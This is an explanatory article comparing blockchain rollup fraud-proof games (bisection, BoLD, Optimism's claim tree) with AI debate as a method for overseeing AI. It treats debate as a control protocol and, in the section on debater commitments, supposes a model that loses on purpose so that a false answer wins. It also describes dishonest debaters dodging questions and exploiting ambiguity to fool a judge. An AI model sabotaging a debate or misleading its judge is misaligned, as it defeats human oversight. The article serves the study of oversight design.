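# What Fraud-Proof Disputes on Blockchain Rollups Teach About AI Debate as an Oversight Method

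## Rollups, AI debate and the assumption of one honest participant

An optimistic rollup runs transactions off a blockchain and posts the results back to it. A posted result stands unless someone disputes it before a deadline. If someone does, the two sides settle the dispute through an interactive game. AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue over the answer to a question in front of a weaker judge, who rewards the more convincing one. Both designs let a weak referee settle questions it could not work out alone, and both need at least one capable participant defending the correct answer. Billions of dollars held in rollups depend on that assumption, so rollup designers have had to learn in some detail how it can fail.

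### What a rollup does

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Ethereum, the blockchain underneath all the rollups discussed here, also runs programs called smart contracts, which hold money and release it under fixed rules. Nobody is in charge of the ledger, so each computer re-executes the transactions to check its own copy. This makes computation expensive, because a calculation that would cost a fraction of a cent on a rented server has to run thousands of times. Adding computers to the network doesn't increase its capacity, since each one repeats the same work. Users bid for the limited capacity with fees.

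A rollup processes transactions outside Ethereum, its base chain. An operator collects the transactions, runs them on ordinary servers and publishes the compressed transaction data to Ethereum, along with a short fingerprint of the resulting state (everybody's balances and the memory of every program). The computation is deterministic, so anyone who downloads the data can rerun it and check the fingerprint. Ethereum stores the data but does not run the transactions, so it cannot verify the fingerprint this way. Some rollups therefore supply a validity proof (often called a ZK proof), a short cryptographic proof that somebody did the computation correctly. An optimistic rollup instead allows time for objections before accepting the fingerprint.

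### One withdrawal

Suppose a user holds 10 ETH, Ethereum's currency, on Arbitrum One, a large rollup built by Offchain Labs, and wants to move it back to Ethereum. When the user deposited the ETH, a contract on Ethereum called the bridge locked it, and the rollup credited the user with a matching balance. To withdraw, the user sends a transaction on the rollup that deletes this balance and records the user's claim to 10 ETH from the bridge.

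Before the bridge pays, someone, called the claimant, has to post a claim about the rollup's state after a batch of transactions that includes the withdrawal. Rollup documents usually call the claimant a proposer, and the claim is called an "assertion" on Arbitrum and an "output root" on Optimism. Posting claims requires a bond, which the claimant loses if a competing claim wins. The bond on Arbitrum One is 3,600 ETH, according to *BoLD*, the technical description of Arbitrum's dispute protocol. Once the claim is posted, a challenge window opens, and if nobody challenges the claim within 6.4 days, anyone can confirm it. The user then shows the base chain that the withdrawal is part of the confirmed state, and the bridge pays out the 10 ETH.

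Now suppose the claim is false. The claimant has made up a state in which the bridge owes them everything it holds, and has posted that state's fingerprint. On the base chain, it looks like any other fingerprint. If nobody challenges the claim before the window closes, the bridge will pay the claimant the stolen funds.

The safeguard is a challenger who reruns the batch, gets a different fingerprint and posts a rival claim backed by a bond. The two sides then go through a fraud proof, in which the challenger shows the base chain that a claim is false. Arbitrum One does this by bisection, which repeatedly halves the disputed computation until the parties disagree about a single step, small enough for the base chain to run itself. The thief loses the bond, and the honest user still gets the 10 ETH, though later than planned.

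### Scalable oversight and AI debate

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of their output, which works as long as people can tell good output from bad. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described how this stops working as tasks get harder. People can demonstrate some tasks and can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a backflip by a robot with an unfamiliar body. On harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a person to notice, and the flaws may themselves need an explanation that the person cannot check. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly.

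Irving and his coauthors proposed debate for such cases. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge did not have to know about passports beforehand, because each agent had a reason to bring up whatever hurt the other. The method rests on their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, agents that train by playing against each other should move toward telling the truth. They write that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

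### A common ancestry

Theoretical computer scientists had been studying this kind of arrangement for decades, with a weak verifier consulting several powerful provers, one of them honest. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) traces it to papers by Uriel Feige and coauthors from 1988 and 1997. The 1997 paper, written with Joe Kilian, also observed that the provers can be seen as competitors. In 2011 Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum brought the idea closer to practical use with a method that became known as refereed delegation of computation. A client gives the same program to several servers and acts as referee where their answers differ.

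Truebit, a 2017 design by Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner, brought a game of this type to Ethereum and backed it with deposits. The 2018 Arbitrum paper, from a group at Princeton, described a complete smart contract system built around one. Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate the same year, drawing on complexity theory. For the special case of a long deterministic simulation, they arrived at the same halving procedure that Arbitrum uses.

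Canetti and colleagues make one limit of the resemblance explicit: the known protocols for refereed delegation check fully specified, deterministic computations whose inputs the verifier can read in full. A batch of rollup transactions fits that description, but the choice between Alaska and Bali does not, because no program defines the right answer and the relevant facts are scattered around the world.

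### The assumption, stated exactly

The definition that Canetti and colleagues give for two provers becomes quite short when the task is a plain computation. Write f(x) for the correct result, P₀ and P₁ for the two provers and V for the referee. The protocol works if, for b = 0 and for b = 1, whenever P_b follows the protocol and whatever strategy the other prover uses,

Pr[V outputs f(x)] ≥ 1 − β,

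where β is a small allowance for error. V does not need to know which prover is the honest one. A rollup has any number of participants in place of two, and Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, speak of a "1-of-N" assumption: a single honest participant is enough for safety, even against a crowd of liars. This is a far weaker demand than the honest majority that a vote would need. In Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* the developers accordingly expect very few claimants on Arbitrum One, since one is enough.

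"Honest" in this definition means following the prescribed algorithm, whatever the participant's motives. AI debate does not assume that either debater is honest; the hope is that honesty is the winning strategy for two agents who care only about winning. Canetti and colleagues think that protocols of this kind often keep their guarantees when both provers are strategic and have opposite goals, and they point to commercial systems that pay provers for telling the truth. This supports the claim but falls well short of proving it. Debate also depends on the claim more than rollups do, because a rollup user who trusts nobody can, with enough money and skill, run the software and become the honest participant. The judge of an AI debate cannot take the honest debater's place, since debate is used because the judge cannot do the task unaided.

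Even for rollups, following the protocol involves more than the phrase suggests. In *Fraud proofs war*, a talk at an Ethereum conference, Donno (2024) recalled that designers first hoped one honest challenger would be enough to protect a rollup, and said that attacks which try to outspend the defenders had made this much more complex. Anchuri and colleagues, most of them at Offchain Labs, list what their own company's protocol requires of the honest party: run the rollup's whole computation, lock up the bond and stand ready to make every required move in a dispute. The assumption of one honest participant can be broken down into six conditions.

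1. An honest party exists. Somebody outside the liar's control wants the true result to win. In AI debate the two debaters may be copies of one model, in which case a single flaw in training can spoil both.
2. The honest party is checking. On a rollup this means rerunning every batch, and Anchuri and colleagues note that such work typically goes unpaid as long as every claim is true.
3. The honest party can find the error. A rollup challenger compares two records of the same computation and sees where they part. A debater may be sure that a conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step of a long argument is wrong.
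4. The honest party can afford the dispute. On OP Mainnet, the main rollup of the Optimism project, the bonds for playing a bisection to its deepest level add up to about 691 ETH, by the count in L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet*, an entry on a site that monitors rollups. Debaters post no bonds, but long arguments use up computing time and the judge's patience.
5. The base chain records the honest party's moves in time. An attacker who can keep a challenger's transactions off the base chain until the clock runs out wins without having to be right. Debate has a milder relative of this in its limit on the number of statements.
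6. The referee is correct. The contract that runs the final step is software and can have bugs, and on most rollups a committee can replace it. In a debate the referee is a person, or a model trained to imitate one, and can be talked into things.

The definition assumes the referee is correct and uses the word "honest" to cover the other five conditions on the list.

### Who can dispute a claim, and how much depends on it

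For years the large rollups restricted these roles to parties they had approved, but the largest have since opened them to anyone. Arbitrum's current dispute protocol, BoLD, replaced an approved list of participants with open participation when it went live (The Block, *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD on mainnet for permissionless validation*). Anchuri and colleagues describe both Arbitrum and Base, the rollup run by the exchange Coinbase, as open to anyone. OP Mainnet lets anyone with sufficient funds post or challenge a claim, and two smaller rollups, Ink and Unichain, run on the same code and have the same L2BEAT rating. The amounts below are from L2BEAT's *Value Secured* as of October 24, 2026.

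| Rollup | Total value | Held in the rollup's own bridge | How a challenger disputes a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | $14.94 billion | $2.73 billion | One transaction with a validity proof |
| Arbitrum One | $10.11 billion | $3.31 billion | Bisection |
| OP Mainnet | $1.77 billion | $1.14 billion | Bisection |
| Ink | $0.37 billion | $0.05 billion | Bisection |
| Unichain | $0.09 billion | $0.04 billion | Bisection |

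The totals come to about $27.3 billion, or 88% of the value L2BEAT counts on rollups of all kinds. That figure overstates how much the dispute systems protect, because it includes tokens that companies issue directly on the rollups and tokens that arrived over other firms' bridges. A thief with a false claim could not withdraw either kind from a rollup's own bridge. The five rollups' own bridges hold about $7.3 billion, which is a better measure of what a successful false claim could steal.

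Unlike the other rollups in the table, Base no longer uses bisection, which it replaced on May 26, 2026. Base gave two reasons for the change: withdrawals took at least seven days, and every bad claim needed a challenger, so a false state could go through if challengers ran short of money for all the disputes. A claim on Base now arrives with a proof attached, usually a signed statement from secure hardware that has rerun the transactions. According to L2BEAT's *Base Chain*, anyone who recomputes the state and finds such a claim false can overturn it with a validity proof in a single round and collect the claimant's bond of 0.05 ETH. The new design still needs an honest party to check claims, but that party no longer has to fund and survive a long exchange of moves. The largest optimistic rollup has therefore abandoned the game that AI debate resembles. Debate can't make the same change,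 because nobody can write a validity proof for an argument about, for example, where to go on vacation.

Open disputes are still the exception among smaller rollups. The Superchain, a family of rollups built on Optimism's code, had 20 members on October 23, 2026. L2BEAT rated only OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain at Stage 1, the level at which users can withdraw their money even if the operators turn malicious and the security council, the committee with emergency powers over the contracts, disappears. L2BEAT also lists most of the other 17 as having interactive fraud proofs. One of these, World Chain, holds nearly $500 million, and its users cannot withdraw if the approved claimants stop posting claims.

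## How a dispute is narrowed to one checkable step

If two parties run a computation from the same state under the same rules but report different results, there must be a first step at which their records differ. Bisection finds that step by repeatedly halving the disputed range, which takes a few rounds even for a very long computation.

### A dispute over sixteen steps

In *The game's afoot*, the developer clabby (2023) demonstrated Optimism's dispute game with a toy version. Its computation has 16 steps, each of which replaces a letter with the next letter of the alphabet. Suppose the computation starts at a. The correct result is q, but a claimant posts r. The claimant's record follows the alphabet for ten steps, jumps from k to m in step 11, then continues normally. A challenger has run the same computation and got q. The base chain in this example can run one step, but not all 16.

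In each round, the claimant posts the letter at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and the challenger compares it with their own record. If the letters match, the challenger disputes the second half; if they differ, the challenger disputes the first.

| Round | Disputed steps | Midpoint | Claimant's letter | Challenger's letter | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | after step 8 | i | i | 9–16 |
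| 2 | 9–16 | after step 12 | n | m | 9–12 |
| 3 | 9–12 | after step 10 | k | k | 11–12 |
| 4 | 11–12 | after step 11 | m | l | 11 |

Only step 11 is left. Both parties agree that it starts from k, and the claimant has committed to m as its result. The base chain applies the rule to k once, gets l instead of m, and decides against the claimant. This last move is called the one-step proof, and it settles the dispute without the base chain running the other fifteen steps.

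The claimant would have lost even with different midpoints. If they had posted anything but i in the first round, the challenger would have disputed the first half instead. The challenger always picks a half that begins with a correct state and ends with a wrong one, so the dispute ends at a step from a correct state to a wrong one, which cannot be valid. An honest claimant posts only correct states, so the final step is valid whichever halves a dishonest challenger picks. With two players, the honest one therefore wins as long as they move in time.

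Each round halves the disputed stretch, so narrowing n steps to one takes log₂ n rounds (rounded up if n is not a power of two). Doubling the computation adds only one round, so a million steps take 20 rounds and a billion take 30. The parties can also use fewer rounds by sending longer messages. According to Arbitrum's researchers, in the version of the game that Arbitrum first deployed, a party cut the disputed stretch into k pieces at a time, which divides the number of rounds by log₂ k. With k = 4, the alphabet dispute would take two rounds.

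### The sizes in use

On Arbitrum One, a single claim covers at most 2^26 blocks (about 67 million), where a block is a bundle of transactions that the rollup processes together. According to Arbitrum's documentation, executing one block takes up to 2^42 steps. The longest possible dispute therefore spans 2^68 steps, roughly 295 billion billion, and 68 halvings reduce it to one. The parties work through three levels, using the first 26 halvings to find the disputed block, the next 19 to find a stretch of 2^23 steps within it, and the last 23 to find the single step.

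Optimism's game has two parts. The standard maximum depth is 73, according to Optimism's *Fault proofs reference*. Down to depth 30, the players argue about the rollup's state after particular blocks, of which there can be about a billion. At depth 31, a party commits to the execution of one disputed block, and 42 more levels narrow the dispute to a single instruction. The two systems thus allow the same number of steps per block.

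These are ceilings, and a real claim would normally cover far fewer blocks. Arbitrum's software fills the unused places by repeating the last block.

### The program, the machine and the data

To check letters of the alphabet, the referee needs to know only one rule. A rollup's rules fill a large piece of software, and putting all of it on the base chain would defeat the purpose of having a rollup. The designers avoid this by using a deterministic program, a virtual machine with very simple instructions, and a way to check input data.

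The program takes the transactions recorded on the base chain, recomputes the rollup's state and compares it with the disputed claim. In the design that Base documents, it outputs 0 if the claim is correct and another number if the claim is wrong or the program crashes, so a crash during the check makes the claim fail. The documentation justifies this by putting safety (no false claim gets through) ahead of liveness (true claims get through in bounded time).

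Bisection works only if everyone who runs the program on the same inputs gets the same state after every step. If the program read the computer's clock or drew random numbers, two honest parties could start a step from the same state and end it in different ones, and one of them would wrongly lose the dispute.

The virtual machine makes the steps small. Early designers had the referee execute steps of a purpose-built machine, but developers wanted to run ordinary Ethereum programs, whose rules are much richer. *Specular* (2022), which proposes a different approach, describes how developers of popular rollups compile the rollup's software into a low-level processor instruction set such as MIPS and give the referee a commitment to the compiled instructions in advance. Arbitrum does the same with WebAssembly, a compact format that web browsers also run. A single instruction, such as adding two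 numbers or copying a value in memory, is simple enough for a contract on the base chain to emulate.

The contract holds only a fingerprint of the machine's memory. The party making the one-step proof supplies the few pieces of memory that the instruction uses and proves that they match the fingerprint. A Merkle tree keeps this proof short. It combines the fingerprints of many pieces of data in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint, the root, remains. To prove that a piece belongs under the root, a party supplies only the neighboring fingerprint at each level on the way up, which is four fingerprints if there are sixteen pieces.

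This works only if the emulator on the base chain and the participants' software behave identically, since a bug in either could make the honest party lose.

The program also has to read data from outside the machine, such as a transaction or an old account balance. If a party could supply a fake transaction, the base chain would execute the disputed step correctly and still reach a false result. The program therefore requests each piece of data by its fingerprint. Anyone can deliver the piece to a contract called the pre-image oracle, which computes the fingerprint itself and accepts only a match. A dishonest party therefore can't substitute false data, and if it withholds data, someone else can deliver it. The chain of fingerprints begins with a recent block of the base chain, which fixes everything recorded there before it.

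When a piece of data is too large for one transaction, a party on Optimism's system uploads it in parts, together with the intermediate results of the fingerprint calculation. The upload has its own small fraud proof. For 24 hours, anyone who finds a wrong intermediate result can have the base chain recompute that one stage.

### Losing on purpose

The two-player game is essentially the one that Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described in 2011, with clocks added. It becomes vulnerable when anyone can join, because a saboteur can defend a true claim and lose on purpose. Suppose a saboteur posts the true claim, q, and an accomplice who has posted r challenges it. In the first round, the saboteur says that the letter after step 8 is j, when it is really i. The accomplice disputes the first half. The saboteur then answers truthfully that the letter is e after step 4, g after step 6 and h after step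 7. Only step 8 is left to check, and it supposedly turns h into j. The base chain runs that step, gets i and rules against the saboteur.

The ruling is correct because the saboteur lied about step 8, but nobody has shown that q is wrong. If the rollup rejected q along with its defender, the false r could win. Coutinho (2024) describes the problem in *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*: "it doesn't reveal lies, it reveals liars." Coutinho works on Cartesi, a rollup project with its own dispute protocol, and says Cartesi's first version had this flaw.

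The original game could therefore disqualify only participants, not claims, so every honest participant had to post a bond and defend their claim themselves, even if ten others had posted the same one. They could not team up, because any of the others might be a saboteur. With M honest and N dishonest participants, there could be M × N separate games. For example, three honest participants facing ten dishonest ones could have to play 30 games to defend one result.

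Arbitrum avoided that by limiting each participant to one game at a time, but saboteurs could then delay the result by losing slowly, one after another. Arbitrum's researchers say this attack is why the rollup had an approved list of just over ten well-known parties. Arbitrum dropped the list when it switched to BoLD on February 12, 2025.

### Committing to the whole history

In the sabotaged game, the claim fixed only the last letter, so the saboteur could make up the midpoints. Cartesi published a remedy in December 2022, and Offchain Labs published a similar one, the first version of BoLD, in August 2023. Both teams say they developed their designs independently.

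Under either design, a claimant commits to the state after every step. For the alphabet computation, these states are the letters b through q. The claimant puts the 16 letters into a Merkle tree and posts its root as part of the claim. A midpoint then counts only if it comes with a proof that it is at the right place under that root. A saboteur who has posted the true root can't claim that the state after step 8 is j, because only i has a valid proof. To get around this, the saboteur would have to find two histories with the same root, which good fingerprint functions make practically impossible.

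The saboteur could instead put j into the history from the start. This history also ends in q, but it has a different root, so it is a different claim and can lose without defeating the true one.

A player defending the true claim can therefore lose on purpose only by staying silent, and that no longer works once other people can step in. The commitment determines every correct answer, so anyone who has run the computation can make the next move for the claim. Arbitrum's researchers call this "trustless cooperation." Honest participants need only one bond on the true claim among them, and they can build on moves by strangers, including those who later turn out to be dishonest. The researchers proved that the true claim wins against any number of liars if the fingerprint function is secure, an attacker can block moves only for a limited total time, and at least one honest party makes every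 required move.

Producing a complete history takes a lot of computation. For one Arbitrum block, it could need 2^42 fingerprints, about 4.4 trillion. At the usual 32 bytes each, they would fill about 140 terabytes. (Arbitrum's documentation gives 4.35 terabytes, or about one byte per fingerprint.) Arbitrum therefore narrows a dispute in three levels. The first history records only the state after each block, the second records the state after every 2^23 steps of the disputed block, and the third records every step of the disputed stretch. Following one dispute through all three levels takes at most about 76 million fingerprints, though the participant still has to run the computation to get them. Cartesi's design also starts with coarse histories and uses finer ones where needed.

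Coarse histories let the saboteur interfere again, because the first history fixes the states before and after a block but none of the states inside it. The saboteur can open the second level on behalf of the true claim and post a false history there. BoLD allows several second-level histories for the same claim, and the claim needs only one of them to succeed. An honest participant who sees the false history posts the right one next to it, putting up another bond to do so. The BoLD paper calls the false histories "frenemies". They can't overturn the result, but the record on the base chain may not show which of the claim's supposed defenders should get their money back.

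### Optimism's tree of claims

Optimism's designers took another route. A claim in their game still concerns the state at one point of the computation, with no history attached. What they changed is how the referee decides. Anyone can reply to any claim with a claim of their own, and the replies form a tree. Once the time for moves has run out, the referee works through the tree from the bottom up, following a rule set out in Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game*, the specification of the game:

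- A claim falls if at least one reply to it stands.
- A claim stands if every reply to it falls, or if it has no replies.

The specification calls a claim that fails "countered" and one that stands "uncountered". At the deepest level, nobody can reply with another claim, so only a one-step proof can counter a claim there.

Suppose Alice posts the true result of the alphabet computation, q. Bob attacks it with the false claim that the letter after step 8 is j. Carol, who doesn't know Alice, attacks Bob's claim with the true claim that the letter after step 4 is e. Nobody replies to Carol before time runs out, so under the rule her claim stands and Bob's falls. Bob's was the only reply to Alice, so Alice's claim stands and the rollup accepts q. If Bob instead answers Carol, the argument moves further down the tree, and honest players can keep answering him until the base chain runs a single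 step.

Suppose a saboteur joins, pretending to help Alice, and also replies to Bob, but falsely claims that the letter after step 4 is f. In the original game, this mistake would have lost the case for whoever made it. Here, Bob gains nothing by refuting the saboteur, because Carol's reply still stands and is enough to defeat his claim. One good defender is therefore enough to protect a claim, even if others defend it badly.

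Bob could also try a subtler attack and reply to Alice with i, the true letter after step 8. He would then be claiming that the computation goes wrong somewhere later. Carol agrees with the letter but not with what Bob wants to prove, so she makes a different kind of move, called a defense, and posts m as the letter after step 12. This moves the dispute into the second half of the computation. Under the strategy that Base documents, honest players defend if the letter matches their own record and attack if it does not, without having to work out who is on their side. A claim can therefore be defeated even though the state it names is correct, because defeating it means rejecting its objection to the claim above it.

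After posting i, Bob can still sabotage the payout by attacking his own claim with a pointless one about an earlier step. The referee will still accept q, but if nobody answers the pointless claim, Bob gets back the bond that should have gone to the honest player, because the rules favor the reply about the earliest point in the computation. Optimism's specification calls such moves "freeloader claims" and has honest players counter them too.

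In clabby's account, an honest player who makes every available move always gets the right result. The specification supports this with an informal argument that a rational liar won't post a false claim, because it will eventually be countered successfully. In April 2024 Arbitrum's researchers wrote that they knew of no analysis establishing the security of the version Optimism had released. They work on a competing protocol, BoLD, but they had published a security proof for it, so the public case for BoLD was stronger at that point.

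### What a debater should commit to

AI debate as Irving and his coauthors first described it has the same weakness as the original two-player game. A debater commits to an answer, such as Alaska, and comes up with the supporting statements during the debate. If it defends the right answer badly, the judge picks the wrong one, even though the judge has learned only that this debater argued badly. The debater may simply be weak, but a model could also take the true side and lose deliberately so that the false answer wins.

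Rollup designers learned that a participant should commit to a position in enough detail that anyone can defend it and nobody can lose the dispute on purpose. In a debate, each debater could write out its argument, including every intermediate claim it depends on, before the other side responds. Its later statements would have to be consistent with what it wrote, and a different model could take over the defense of any part. Optimism's rule suggests a second protection that requires less writing. The judge would count an answer as refuted only if some objection to it survives every reply, no matter which model offers the reply. One model's bad defense would then not defeat an answer that another model can defend well.

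Debate can borrow these ideas only in part. A deterministic program has exactly one correct history, so honest strangers who run it make the same claim and are on the same side without coordinating. Two honest debaters may write different arguments for the same answer, and then neither can continue the other's. Writing out a full argument may also be impossible, as writing out every step of the computation already is for a single Arbitrum block. A debater could follow Arbitrum and commit to an outline first, filling in a part only when the other side disputes it. But a saboteur could then supply bad details for a good outline, so the judge would have to let other models offer better details before rejecting the outline.

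## How AI debate uses the same game

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for open questions such as where to go on vacation, but their main argument for it is mathematical. They replaced the human judge with a simple computer program and worked out which questions two capable debaters could settle in front of it. Some of these questions are about the result of a long computation, and debaters settle them with the same halving game that rollups use.

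### The 2018 game

Since one debater's gain is the other's loss, developers can have one model play both sides and reinforce whatever wins, much as they trained programs to play Go. Once the model has learned to open with answers it can defend, they can skip the debate and use the opening answer. A rollup can't stop relying on challengers in this way, because it pays out on each claim separately and anyone may post the next one.

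The complete case for Alaska over Bali would cover beaches, temperatures and much else. A debate follows only one line of that case, because each statement has to answer the one before, and a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses. Debaters handle a long chain of reasoning by bisection. One debater states the conclusion of the first half, and the opponent chooses which half to dispute. They split that half in the same way until one inference is left for the judge.

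The method assumes that one bad step ruins the argument. But a case built from many pieces of weak evidence can survive the loss of one, so Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece. The opponent can then attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment on commitment. The judge was an image classifier that could recognize a handwritten digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. Two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest agent won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name the false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. The agents used no language, so the result is weak evidence about real arguments, but it is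 consistent with rollup designers' finding that dishonest players are harder to beat when they can make up their position as they go.

### Why a weak judge can reach PSPACE

In the mathematical version, the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. On its own, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one debater may hand it a piece of evidence to check, it can also handle the class NP. (A filled-in sudoku is easy to check even when it was hard to find.) Now let a second debater reply. Alice, who argues for "yes", needs a statement x that convinces the judge H about the question q whatever reply y Bob gives:

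∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1.

The symbols mean "there is an x such that for every y". Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with polynomial memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Another is how a physical system will look after exponentially many steps, provided its state can still be described briefly.

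The proof takes only a few lines because a standard theorem shows that every PSPACE question has this alternating form. Alice can win if the answer is yes, and Bob can win if it is no, whatever the other does. So with perfect play, the judge always gets the right answer.

Bisection keeps a dispute short even when the computation is very long. A computer with S bits of memory has at most 2^S possible states. If it returns to an earlier state, it will loop forever, so a computation that finishes takes fewer than 2^S steps. Repeated halving narrows the dispute to a single step in at most S rounds, and writing down each midpoint takes S bits, so the dispute fits into about S² bits. For S = 68, the limit is 2^68 steps, which is also the length of the longest computation an Arbitrum dispute can cover. For S = 1,000, no computer could finish the longest computations, but a dispute about one would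 still take at most 1,000 rounds.

But an honest debater has to know the correct midpoints, which rollup participants get by running the computation on a server. Nobody can run it for S = 1,000, and the 2018 theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real models to solve all of PSPACE. They also point out that the halving game fails for simulations with random steps, because a liar could choose the randomness so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable.

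### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limited the work that an honest debater has to do and made human judgement part of the computation. Their task is a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out. Most steps are mechanical, but some put a yes-or-no question to a person. The authors treat the person as an oracle, a box that returns answers and whose workings nobody can inspect. This rules out the best-known methods for checking a single powerful prover, which can fail when a computation consults such a box. Two competing provers get around the problem. (*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores when one prover might be enough after all.)

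Alice claims that the instructions lead to "yes", and Bob disputes it. Whichever of them is right must be able to win with a probability above one half by following the protocol, whatever the other does and however much computing power the other uses. This definition resembles the one for refereed delegation but adds a limit on the honest side's work.

The first of their protocols is bisection, with Alice stating the midpoints and Bob picking the halves. In the second, Alice writes out the result of every step in advance. Bob names one step that he considers wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and checks that step, asking a person if the step calls for judgement. A third protocol covers judgements on which people differ. The theorems give these bounds, up to constant factors:

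| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Full transcript | T log T | ℓ log T | constant |
| Full transcript, varying judgements | K²T log T | K² + ℓ log T | K² |

S is the memory that the computation needs, and ℓ is the length of a question put to a person. K measures how much small changes in people's answers can affect the final result.

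The full-transcript protocol works for much the same reason as bisection. If Alice's final answer is wrong, her record contains a faulty step, and Bob can find it because he has carried out the instructions himself. If her record is right, any step he names will pass. Rollup challengers usually can't go straight to the error as Bob can, because the claimant posts only a fingerprint rather than a full record.

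*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. For a computation made of m elementary logic operations, Bob's pointer to the disputed operation takes log₂ m bits, and the operation and its two inputs take three more. The paper gives a total of around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. It again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it counts bits rather than the time a person would need to understand the disputed step.

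### Checking a contract

The 2023 paper uses legal contracts as its motivating example and mentions multimillion-dollar losses from misplaced commas. Suppose a company wants to know whether a draft supply contract with 1,000 clauses matches the terms its negotiators agreed on. The instructions have three steps for each clause: look up the definitions it uses, judge whether it matches the agreed terms, and add one to a tally if it doesn't. The company approves the contract if the tally ends at zero. There are 3,000 steps in total, and 1,000 of them need human judgement.

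Alice recommends approval and supplies a record with 3,000 entries. The agreed terms let the buyer cancel after two late deliveries, but clause 612 requires the two to be consecutive. Alice has marked the clause as a match. Bob, who has also read the contract, names step 1,835, the judgement on clause 612. A person reads the clause, its definitions and the agreed term, and decides that they don't match. Alice loses, and the company needs one human judgement instead of 1,000. If Alice had marked the mismatch correctly but left the tally at zero, Bob would have named step 1,836, and the judge could have caught the mistake without asking a person.

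The person saves work, but each debater still has to carry out all 3,000 steps and predict 1,000 human answers. Checking every pair of clauses for contradictions as well would add 499,500 comparisons. The debaters' work would then grow more than a hundredfold, while the person would still make only one judgement.

If the instructions don't include a check for contradictions, the debate won't find any. The theorem covers whether the debaters carried out the instructions, just as a fraud proof covers whether a claimant ran the rollup's software correctly. A rollup's software defines the correct result, but a checklist for a contract can be incomplete. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let Alice write the plan herself and justify it, and both debaters then check the justification step by step. The result holds only if people could have verified that justification themselves, given enough time.

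### When people disagree

Two lawyers may read clause 612 differently. In the third protocol, Alice therefore states a probability for each judgement, for example that 75% of people would call the clause a match. A yes or a no is then drawn with that probability and recorded. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number to the draw, so neither can choose the result. If Bob disputes the 75%, the judge polls people and compares the result with Alice's figure.

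A poll can't detect a very small error, and small errors in many steps can add up. K limits their combined effect. If no step's probability is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer can be off by at most Kδ. The contract check has a large K because a single mismatch blocks approval. If the probability of a match drops from 100% to 99.99% for each of the 1,000 clauses, the probability of approval drops from 100% to about 90%. K is therefore about 1,000 and K² is about a million, so it would be less work to have people judge every clause.

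The protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues saves a meaningful amount of work only when K is much smaller than the square root of T, which is about 55 in this example. Its constants are also so large that, even for K = 1, the protocol as published polls about 20 million answers to settle one dispute. The theorem shows how the work grows with the size of the task, but nobody could use the protocol in this form.

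### Objections to objections

When a judge can't tell whether an objection is sound, the remedy is to let the other side object to it in turn. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe trying this at OpenAI in late 2019 with people debating tricky physics questions. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions and steered the discussion away from weak points. The researchers then divided the debate into rounds, in which each debater supports a position with a few short claims and objects to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or contest it, and one contested objection becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever the judge picks in the last round wins the debate.

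In the worked example, the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the primes up to 10, where the debater claims five instead of four, and then to those between 5 and 10, where the debater claims two. That count is correct if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice, and if the range excludes 5, it contains only one prime. A dishonest debater who can settle the meaning later will choose whichever reading the opponent isn't attacking.

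The researchers responded by adding cross-examination. The honest debater puts the question to a copy of the opponent that has seen the debate only up to the original claim, so the copy can't adapt its answer to what came later. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check.

Rollups avoid the ambiguity with fingerprints, which identify a state of any size in 32 bytes. Without something like fingerprints, bisection can fail even for computations. Barnes and colleagues consider a computer whose states are too large for the judge to read. The debaters can only describe a midpoint loosely, so the honest one may be unable to say which half is wrong. A similarly loose phrase, "the displacement of the iceberg", caused trouble in their physics debates.

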